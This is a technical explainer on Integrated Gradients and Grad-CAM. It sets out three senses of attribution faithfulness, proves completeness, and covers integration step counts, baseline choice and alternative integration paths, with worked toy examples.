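# Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM: what they guarantee about a classifier's decisions, and their use on executables and network traffic

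## What an attribution is, and three things "faithful" can mean

Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining single decisions of a neural network classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes. Each method takes one input and one output of the network and returns an attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to that output. An attribution for an image is usually shown as a heatmap over the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method of that name for networks that process images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Analysts have since applied both methods to executable files and network traffic.

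People want attributions because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, cite networks that recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by metal tokens. A heatmap can expose such reasons if it is faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the network computes. The proofs about Integrated Gradients and about HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, establish different properties, each narrower than the phrase "provably faithful" suggests.

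### Classifiers, gradients and feature maps

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Logits of 2 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities, because with two classes the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

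A classifier computes its logits from the input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming values by weights learned in training, adds up the products and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. These nonlinear functions allow the effect of one input to depend on the values of all the others. Without them, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

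The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input, each giving the rate at which the chosen output rises as that input alone increases slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, for the inputs or for any layer of internal values, so gradient methods need little computation. But a slope describes the function only near one point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

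Grad-CAM also relies on convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights, a filter, at every position of its input and records the results in a grid called a feature map. A high value in a cell means that the filter's pattern occurs near that position. A fully connected layer mixes all positions into every output, so its outputs no longer show where anything was. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore use the last convolutional layers, where they expect the best compromise between abstract content and position. The resulting heatmap is coarse. In VGG, an image network they used, the last feature maps have only 14 by 14 cells, and so does the heatmap before it is enlarged to fit the image.

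Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). They include the baseline because blaming a cause means comparing what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. (Grad-CAM has no baseline, and it scores cells of the feature maps instead of raw inputs.) Their definition does not specify what counts as a contribution, and most disagreements about faithfulness are about this.

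### One linear model, three senses

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model small enough to check by hand, which predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so C is $115,000. Suppose the model also receives the investor's age, 40, and gives it a coefficient of 0. With zero as the baseline for every input, each input's natural score is its coefficient times its value.

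| Input | Coefficient (the gradient) | Value | Score | Fall in C when the input becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investment | 1.05 | 100,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| Second investment | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Age | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are faithful in three senses, and it pays to give each its own name.

In the *sum sense*, an attribution is faithful if its scores add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. Here 105,000 + 10,000 + 0 = 115,000. This property is called completeness, and Integrated Gradients has it for practically any network.

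In the *location sense*, the scores mark the positions that entered the computation. Both investments have a nonzero score, and age does not. Each score is one of the terms the model added up.

In the *change sense*, the scores predict what happens when someone alters part of the input. Withdrawing the first investment lowers C by 105,000, which is its score. Withdrawing both lowers C by 115,000, the sum of their scores, and halving the second lowers it by 5,000, half of its score.

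So for a linear model the three senses coincide, and the choice of method hardly matters. Ancona and colleagues proved that Integrated Gradients and four other methods give identical scores on a linear model, and that these scores predict the effect of removing any subset of inputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that any method satisfying completeness and two other common axioms reduces to gradient times input when the model is linear. Grad-CAM is an exception. The equivalence proof in *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) covers the other gradient methods in the paper but explicitly excludes Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation.

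The linear case also applies to some convolutional networks. Draelos and Carin point out that a convolutional network ending in a single fully connected layer is a feature extractor followed by an ordinary regression, so its last step is a weighted sum like the one in the table. Their guarantee for HiResCAM depends on this.

### Where the senses separate

A bad attribution can easily satisfy the sum sense. Dividing the 115,000 equally among the three inputs, including age, still gives the right total, so a correct total is weak evidence for anything else.

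*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a more instructive example, in which the inputs interact. The model is f = x₁·x₂, evaluated at the point (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2, and the scores add up to the output, 1. But setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, twice that input's score. Another method, occlusion, scores each input by how much the output falls when that input alone is removed. Its scores are 1 and 1, which match the effect of each single removal but add up to 2, twice the output. Both sets of scores are correct, but the two inputs produce their effect jointly, which no pair of separate numbers can express.

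Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that none of the five methods can predict the effect of removing every subset of inputs unless the model behaves linearly. Their intuition is that a model with 20 inputs has only 20 scores to account for more than a million sets of inputs that someone might remove. They found the same conflict in a trained classifier of handwritten digits when they deleted pixels one at a time, in the order of each method's scores. Deleting by occlusion score changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients did better, presumably because many of the pixels mattered only together.

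The location sense can also differ from the change sense. The function f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + x₂ uses x₁ twice, but the two terms cancel, so changing x₁ never changes the output. A faithful attribution should therefore mark x₁ in the location sense but not in the change sense. Grad-CAM can instead fail in the location sense. Draelos and Carin found that it averages gradients over positions and can therefore highlight places that the network did not use.

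### How researchers define the word

Most authors still use the informal definition in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. Their main concern is to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval is not a test of faithfulness. They also find no consistent formal definition in the literature, note that heatmaps assume input parts contribute independently, as in a linear model, and urge researchers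 to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of passing or failing a method.

Six years later, the definition is not much tighter. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that no single metric is correct. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form and sorted them into three groups. The first requires the scores to predict or track changes in the output. The second requires that disturbing the top-scored parts changes the output. The third requires that the top-scored parts keep the output high on their own, or that disturbing everything else leaves the output unchanged.

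These requirements can conflict. Suppose that a file contains two suspicious strings and that either alone is enough for a high "malicious" logit. An explanation that names only one of them scores well if the test keeps that string and deletes the rest, and badly if the test deletes that string. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three well-known criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue persuasively that a list of scores is not by itself a definite claim, and that only a definite claim can be judged for accuracy. All eight criteria, though, belong to the change sense, since each compares outputs at altered inputs. The location sense is closer to a conception they treat as a rival, in which an explanation is faithful if the internal computation runs through it.

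A stricter definition appeared in August 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only relative to a particular model, a family of interventions (deliberate changes to the input or to internal values) and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of the interventions to within the tolerance. If Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the scores imply, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ.
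- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Otherwise its output there is extrapolation, and a match with the scores means little.

The investment model shows why both conditions are necessary. Agreement holds with a tolerance of zero for any withdrawal. But if every investor in the training data had put at least 50,000 dollars into the first investment, no data would support the model's predicted capital for someone who put nothing into it.

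Madsen and colleagues argue that the usual methods fall short of this standard. Gradient methods, among which they count both Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, fail on agreement because slopes measure the effect of tiny changes, while users care about what happens when parts of the input are removed. Methods that remove parts and watch the output fail on validity, because the zeros or random tokens they insert are unlike the model's training data. The first criticism is slightly unfair to Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes all the way from the baseline. Completeness guarantees that it accounts exactly for the effect of replacing the whole input with the baseline, but not for replacing only part of it. The definition comes from Guide Labs, a company that has built a language model to satisfy it by training on text with masked-out words, so that the model learns to handle missing words.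 That doesn't make the definition wrong, but few classifiers in use have been trained this way.

How closely attribution scores match a feature's measured importance depends on the intervention used to measure it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. On a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal features, the two gave identical scores, as the theory requires. The experimenters then steered 116 features, pushing them up or down at the last token of a text. The scores correlated at only 0.26 with the features' measured importance, and not reliably with the direction of the effect. The correlation with importance was even lower when they steered at every token, a wider change than the scores described.

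### Before computing anything

The first step of an attribution is therefore to write down the exact output, the parts that receive scores and the baseline. These are the opening items of a ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for reporting attributions.

The choice of output matters because attributions for a logit and for a probability can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues start from the logit. If part of a file raises the "malicious" logit from 2 to 5 and the "benign" logit from 0 to 3, the probability of "malicious" stays the same because the difference between the two logits is still 2.

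Even in a linear model, the scores depend on the comparison. If we compare the investor with someone who put 95,000 dollars into the first investment and nothing into the second, the scores become 5,250 and 10,000. They still add up to the difference in capital, 15,250, but the second investment now has the higher score.

The right ranking of inputs also depends on the question being asked. Ancona and colleagues ask of the same model both where the next dollar should go and where the predicted capital came from. The next dollar should go into the second investment, since its gradient is 10 and the first's is 1.05, but the vast majority of the predicted capital came from the first. An analyst who has not decided which question to ask can defend either ranking.

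The written record can be short. For an image classifier, Sarpong and Commey explain the logit of the predicted class, with single pixels as the parts and a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline. An analyst should add to these items the claim that the scores will have to support. "The network used these bytes" is a claim in the location sense, while "Overwriting these bytes with zeros would lower the malicious logit" is a claim in the change sense and includes the change that a test would have to make.

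## Computing Integrated Gradients and checking the sum

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises by 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, but its gradient at the input is 0. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole rise. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which worked for the linear model, also gives 0. Researchers call this problem saturation. The output stops rising once x reaches 1, so the gradient at x = 2 does not reflect the earlier rise.

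Integrated Gradients gets around saturation by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input.

### The formula and the procedure

For part i of the input, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the chosen output, x the input and x′ the baseline. α gives a position on the straight line from the baseline, where α is 0, to the input, where α is 1. The integral is the average slope of F for part i along that line, and the factor in front of it is the difference between the input and the baseline in part i. For f, position α corresponds to x = 2α. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1/2. The difference is 2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

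For a trained network the integral rarely has a usable closed form, so software replaces it with an average over m sample points:

1. Choose the output F, usually the logit or the probability of one class.
2. Fix the baseline x′.
3. Form the m inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m.
4. Compute the gradient of F at each of them and average the m gradients, separately for each part of the input.
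5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and repeat.

With a baseline of zero and m = 1, the procedure reduces to gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

Several recent papers use the logit rather than the probability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses the logit of the predicted class. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) justifies the choice on the grounds that the sigmoid, which turns a single logit into a probability, saturates.

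A one-layer model shows how much this matters. Suppose its logit is the sum of its two inputs, weighted by 1 and 3. For the input (1, 3) the logit is 1 + 9 = 10, and for the baseline (0, 0) it is 0. The sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.5. For such models, Bhusal and colleagues give a closed form of Integrated Gradients that divides the output difference among the inputs in proportion to each input's weight times its distance from the baseline. The scores are therefore 1 and 9 for the logit and about 0.05 and 0.45 for the probability, which are in the same proportion.

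Explaining the probability takes more gradient samples than explaining the logit. The logit's slope is constant along the line, so one sample gives the exact scores. The probability makes almost 99% of its rise in the first half of the line, and five evenly spaced samples catch so little of the steep part that the scores add up to 0.25 instead of 0.5. Gradient times input gives a total of only about 0.0005 for the probability. In a network with many classes, switching from the logit to the probability can also change each feature's share of the total, because each probability depends on every class's logit.

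As for the baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image for image networks and all-zero embeddings for text.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus in a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). As α increases, each part of the input moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

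g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus gives ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the scores, since each term integrates to one IGᵢ. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The argument assumes very little about the network, so it also holds for a badly trained classifier or one with random weights. It determines only the total. How the total divides among the inputs depends on the line along which the gradients were collected.

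The proof does need the gradient to exist in enough places. A ReLU has no slope at the point where it bends, so Sundararajan and colleagues require only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. They note that networks made of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operations qualify. That condition is slightly too loose. A straight line occupies no volume in a space of two or more dimensions, so a function can be differentiable almost everywhere in the space but nowhere on the line from the baseline to the input. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) has a crease wherever its two inputs are equal. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on that crease, where the gradient doesn't exist, so the formula is undefined.

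*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) states the conditions for completeness more carefully. Integrated Gradients is complete if F is continuously differentiable. It is also complete if F changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input and is differentiable at almost every point of each line between an input and a baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, also place the differentiability requirement on the path. Few real inputs will have a path that runs along points where F is not differentiable, so the sum holds for practical purposes. Approximating the integral with a finite number of samples causes more error.

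### How many steps are enough

For f, the exact score is 1. Sampling at the right-hand end of each step gives the following approximations.

| Steps | Samples with slope 1 | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With 5 steps, the samples lie at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five slopes are 1, so the average is 0.4 and the score is 0.8. With 6 steps, the error is larger because one sample falls exactly on the bend at x = 1, where software usually takes the slope of the ReLU to be 0. So the error shrinks overall as steps are added, but not with every increase. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same long-run trend for a variant of the method on synthetic data, where doubling the number of steps roughly halved the gap.

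Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, with one gradient call each, which they found usually brings the sum within 5% of the output difference. They advise developers to check the sum each time and add steps if the gap is too large. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps because its output was highly nonlinear.

The 5% figure is now the usual tolerance, though nobody has derived it. Google Cloud's *Improving explanations*, a guide to its explanation service, suggests changing the settings when the approximation error exceeds 0.05. The service's reference manual advises starting at 50 steps and increasing gradually, but the service allows at most 100. The software library Captum also defaults to 50 steps. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the function returns the gap only on request, so an analyst who keeps the default settings never sees it.

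These limits are too low for some language models. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the gap for BERT and RoBERTa, two language models fine-tuned to classify text, on 100 texts drawn at random from each dataset. For the large version of BERT on news articles, the gap fell to 5% at some point in the first 100 steps for just over 60 of the 100 texts, and in the first 1,000 steps for 98. These counts probably overstate how many texts stayed within 5%, because they record the first time the gap fell that low, and it could rise again afterwards. At a fixed 5,000 steps, some texts still had a gap of more than 700%.

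Makino and colleagues attribute the errors to how the gradient changes along the line. It is close to 0 for most of the line but jumps sharply at a few positions, which differ from text to text. In one case, 270 evenly spaced samples missed a large spike that 870 samples caught. The resulting errors were concentrated on a few words, so they can mislead anyone reading a heatmap. Makino and colleagues advise setting the number of steps separately for each input, for instance by doubling it until the error settles.

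Other researchers have arrived at very different numbers:

- For the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found little improvement beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly, and the experimenters gave it 1,000.
- In *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains Earth-system models, 64 steps accounted for 99.99% of the output difference. The pattern of scores had already settled after 4 steps, while the sum was still noticeably off for some predictions.
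- *XU-RS* (2026) compares a prompt to a language model with 128 reference inputs. The calculation used 512 sample points for 123 of the references and 2,048 for the other five. That took 73,216 gradient evaluations, against 262,144 for 2,048 points throughout.

The result from *GNN-VIEW* suggests that an analyst may need fewer steps to get a ranking than to report attribution values. But it comes from one kind of model, and the errors in Makino and colleagues' texts were the kind that would change a ranking.

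### Choosing where to sample

More steps require more passes through the network, so several researchers have tried to place the samples better. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for sampling at the left-hand end of each step. If h(α) is the gradient at position α, the error is at most about half the sum, over all steps, of |h′(α)| times the square of the step's length. The paper's algorithm therefore uses shorter steps where the gradient changes fast. The derivation assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but the gradient of f is constant except for one jump. This makes h′ equal to 0 wherever it exists, so the bound would give an error of 0.

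Captum and Google Cloud use Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces its m samples unevenly and weights them so that the result is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Google Cloud describes this as more accurate than an evenly spaced sum, which is true for smooth functions. *GRALIS* (2026) states how smooth a function must be for the faster error rates to hold. But when Makino and colleagues tried both methods on their language models, the evenly spaced sum did consistently better. The function f shows how that can happen. Five Gauss-Legendre samples, one of which falls on the bend, give a score of 0.72, while five evenly spaced samples give 0.8, although four Gauss-Legendre samples happen to give exactly 1.

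Changing the network can remove the error altogether. In *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the ReLUs and normalisation layers of a graph network with polynomial operations. In their four-block network, the gradient along the line is a polynomial of degree at most 15, so 8 Gauss-Legendre samples integrate it exactly, and in their tests the gap fell to the level of rounding error. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of five datasets and rose on the fifth. The method does not help an analyst whose existing classifier contains ReLUs, and the guarantee covers only logits, because the softmax is not a polynomial.

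### What a small gap can hide

Feng and colleagues also prove that, for evenly spaced sums, the gap exactly equals the numerical integration error in the total. Errors in individual scores can cancel, as they do in F(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) − f(x₂) with both inputs at 2 and both baselines at 0. The exact scores are 1 and −1. Five steps give 0.8 and −0.8, each off by 20%, but they add up to 0, the true output difference, so the check passes with no gap.

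*Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) reports a test that can catch such cases. The paper explains the predictions of two networks for a property of porous crystals. Besides applying the usual 5% limit on the gap, it compares each score at two step counts, such as 256 and 512. A score counts as stable only if it changes by no more than 5% of its size plus a small constant. In the cancelling example, the scores change from ±0.8 at 5 steps to ±0.96 at 25, so both would fail. For the crystals, one network's summed scores met the 5% limit on the gap in 96.4% of cases at 256 steps and 99.2% at 512.

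In the same example, the gap can't be expressed as a percentage of the output difference, because that difference is 0. When the input and the baseline produce nearly equal outputs, a tiny error becomes a very large percentage, and Makino and colleagues' figures have this problem too. The work on crystals sets a minimum for the divisor. Google Cloud suggests that users consider another baseline if the two outputs differ by less than 0.05, which seems the better remedy because a difference that small leaves little to explain.

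### Dividing the credit for a minimum

Even exactly computed scores can surprise people. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its inputs, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line from baseline to input, the inputs are (α, 3α), so x₁ is smaller everywhere after the start. The slope there is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 × 1 = 1 and x₂ a score of 3 × 0 = 0.

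The Shapley-Shubik method, which economists devised for sharing costs, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the change it produces. It then averages over all possible orders:

| Order | Change when x₁ switches | Change when x₂ switches |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0, as min(1, 0) = 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first | 1 | 0, as min(0, 3) = 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

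Both sets of scores add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one over the other "somewhat subjective", which is fair if no one has specified what the scores are for. In the change sense, the score of 0 for x₂ is right for some changes and wrong for others. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 leaves the output at 1, but lowering x₂ to 0 lowers the output to 0. An analyst would therefore be mistaken to conclude from the score that removing x₂ wouldn't change the output.

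Integrated Gradients has a clearer advantage in how much computation it needs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so following one order takes 10,000 calls to the network, and there are 10,000 factorial possible orders.

### What the scores revealed in 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on five networks, including one that sorted questions about tables by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. They hoped to find trigger phrases that a programmer could turn into rules. The highest-scored words mostly matched rules already in use, such as "how many" indicating a number. The scores also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a number as well. They also indicated that the network wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The evidence is a highlighted question about whether the basketball player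 Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish. Replacing the name and running the network again would have tested the claim directly, but Sundararajan and colleagues do not report doing so.

The chemistry application has better support. The networks used features of a molecule's atoms and pairs of atoms to predict whether it would act on a given biological target. For one active molecule, pairs joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%, meaning that they lowered the output relative to the baseline. By completeness, all the contributions add up to the prediction score minus the baseline's score, so if the baseline's score is close to 0, the remaining 57% must come from the single atoms.

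In another network of the same family, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. A chemist would expect the neighbours to matter. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of pairs of atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally. They could therefore confirm the defect from the design, without relying on the attribution method.

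## Choosing the baseline and the path

Completeness holds for every baseline, so a small gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from baseline to input shows that the numerical integration was accurate but is not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

Changing the baseline changes what the scores measure. For the product F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 1/2 each with baseline (0, 0). With baseline (0, 1), the points on the line from baseline to input are (α, 1). Along this line, x₁ changes by 1 and its slope equals x₂, which is always 1, so x₁ scores 1 × 1 = 1. The slope for x₂ averages 1/2, but x₂ does not change, so it scores 0 × 1/2 = 0.

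The output is 0 at both baselines, so both pairs of scores correctly add up to 1. An analyst who starts from (0, 0) is asking how x₁ and x₂ share the credit for the output when both were absent at first. One who starts from (0, 1) takes x₂ for granted and asks what x₁ added. Both questions are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the scores alone which one the analyst asked.

### Why black pixels get no credit

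The usual baseline for image networks is a black image. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. That difference is 0 for a black pixel, so the pixel scores 0 however much the network relies on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies a blackbird. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) call the problem baseline blindness in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* and show it in a photograph of a ski mask.

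Baselines of other colours have the same problem. Suppose that x is the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that the output is F(x) = 1 − x, so the model responds to darkness. A black pixel gives an output of 1 but scores 0 against a black baseline. It scores 1 against a white baseline, because the slope and the pixel's difference from the baseline are both −1, and their product is 1. However, white pixels score 0 against a white baseline.

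A TensorFlow tutorial that Lundstrom and colleagues cite averages the scores from a black and a white baseline. In this model, that gives the black pixel a score of 1/2 but moves the blind spot to mid-grey, because a pixel with x = 1/2 scores −1/2 against black and 1/2 against white, which average to 0.

The zero for a black pixel is calculated correctly. In the change sense, it is right about one change, since painting a black pixel black has no effect. People misread it when they conclude that the network ignored the pixel, which is a claim in the location sense.

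### The published baselines and the reasons for them

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a baseline. The network's output for it should be close to 0, so that the attributions account for nearly all of the output being explained, and it should contain no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until the network's output for "elephant" is 0. With that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for a picture of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

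Both a black image and an image of random noise meet the second condition. Sundararajan and colleagues lean towards black on visual grounds, because it may show edges more cleanly. Their baseline for text, the all-zero embedding, does not correspond to any real text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero would represent a completely unimportant word.

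Other researchers have proposed alternatives, each to repair a particular fault:

- Random noise has no single colour, so it does not single out one shade of pixel for a score of 0.
- Expected Gradients draws baselines from the training data and averages the scores. Its designers object that black and white images are unlike anything the network saw in training. The scores then compare the input with typical examples, and the analyst needs access to suitable data.
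- A blurred copy of the input keeps its broad areas of colour and loses its detail. The scores then describe what the detail added, which may be a small part of the output if the network recognises the object by its colour.

When an analyst averages scores over several baselines, the averaged scores add up to the classifier's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines. Each baseline needs its own set of gradients, so averaging takes more computation. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes sampling along a line segment to reduce the dependence on a single baseline with less computation.

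### What a different path can change

The path from baseline to input need not be straight. For a path γ that starts at the baseline when t is 0 and reaches the input when t is 1, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

At each moment the formula multiplies the slope for the input by the speed at which that input is changing. For the product x₁ × x₂, three routes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) give three different answers:

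| Route | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Raise x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Raise x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

If x₁ rises while x₂ is still 0, the output does not change, so x₁ gets no credit. All the credit goes to x₂, which rises later.

Every row adds up to 1. Kavak and Wachinger point out that this is true in general. Completeness determines the total once the endpoints are fixed, so changing the path can only move credit from some inputs to others. Changing the baseline can also change the total.

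The path affects the scores only when inputs interact, so it makes no difference in an additive model, F(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), which has a separate function for each input. The slope for xᵢ is gᵢ′(xᵢ), which doesn't depend on the other inputs, so any path gives input i a score of gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ). For the investor's capital, for example, it doesn't matter which investment grows first.

A new path will also fail to fix baseline blindness if every input moves steadily from its baseline value to its final value, because a pixel whose two values are equal never changes. Kavak and Wachinger note that other paths can give such a pixel credit by changing it on the way and then changing it back. The resulting credit can be odd, though. In the product example with baseline (0, 1), suppose the path goes through (0, 0) and (1, 0) to (1, 1). The output stays at 0 until the last stretch, where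 x₂ returns to 1 and receives the whole score. x₁ scores 0, even though it is the only one of the two whose final value differs from its baseline value.

### Paths that avoid erratic gradients

Most new paths are designed to remove noise from Integrated Gradients heatmaps, which often look speckled. Many researchers attribute the speckling to erratic gradients at the images between the baseline and the input.

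*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) starts from the baseline and repeatedly picks the pixels with the smallest slopes, for example the lowest 10%. It moves only those pixels towards their values in the input, and drops each one once it gets there. Most of the movement therefore happens where the output barely responds. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly describe the method as following the steepest slopes. In the original experiments, the maps were less noisy and beat related methods on nearly every measure. But each pixel only ever moves towards its input value, so with a black baseline, pixels that are black in the input still get no credit.

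Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, object that moving a few pixels at a time produces images unlike any photograph. Neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together, along edges and textures, so realistic images occupy only a thin region, called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel values. A network's gradients outside that region may mean little, because the network was not trained on such inputs.

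To fix this, Kim and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and turn codes back into images. They encode the baseline and the input, apply the guided procedure to the code, decode each intermediate code into an image and add up the classifier's gradients over those images. They prove that the path stays on the data manifold if the autoencoder reproduces every realistic image perfectly. They acknowledge that no real autoencoder does this, but they report better results than earlier path methods on several datasets and classifiers. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) also uses a variational autoencoder, but takes the shortest curve along the learned region instead of looking for small slopes.

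*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the support for these methods. Across five image datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs, attributions tended to be more structured and explanatory the more closely they followed the directions in which real data vary. This supports their plausibility more than their faithfulness, since a structured map can still misrepresent the network. Bordt and colleagues also found that ordinary Integrated Gradients already follows those directions more closely than the raw gradient does.

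Some methods produce gradual, natural-looking paths without training a generator. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation, to break the difference between baseline and input into components. It adds the largest components first, so broad structure appears before detail.

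### The case for generated paths

In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the most careful argument for using a generative model. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's gradients to choose the path, so a quirk in those gradients affects both the path and the scores. Zhang and colleagues want a path that doesn't depend on the classifier, so they propose taking it from whichever transformation of random noise into realistic images has the lowest average squared speed.

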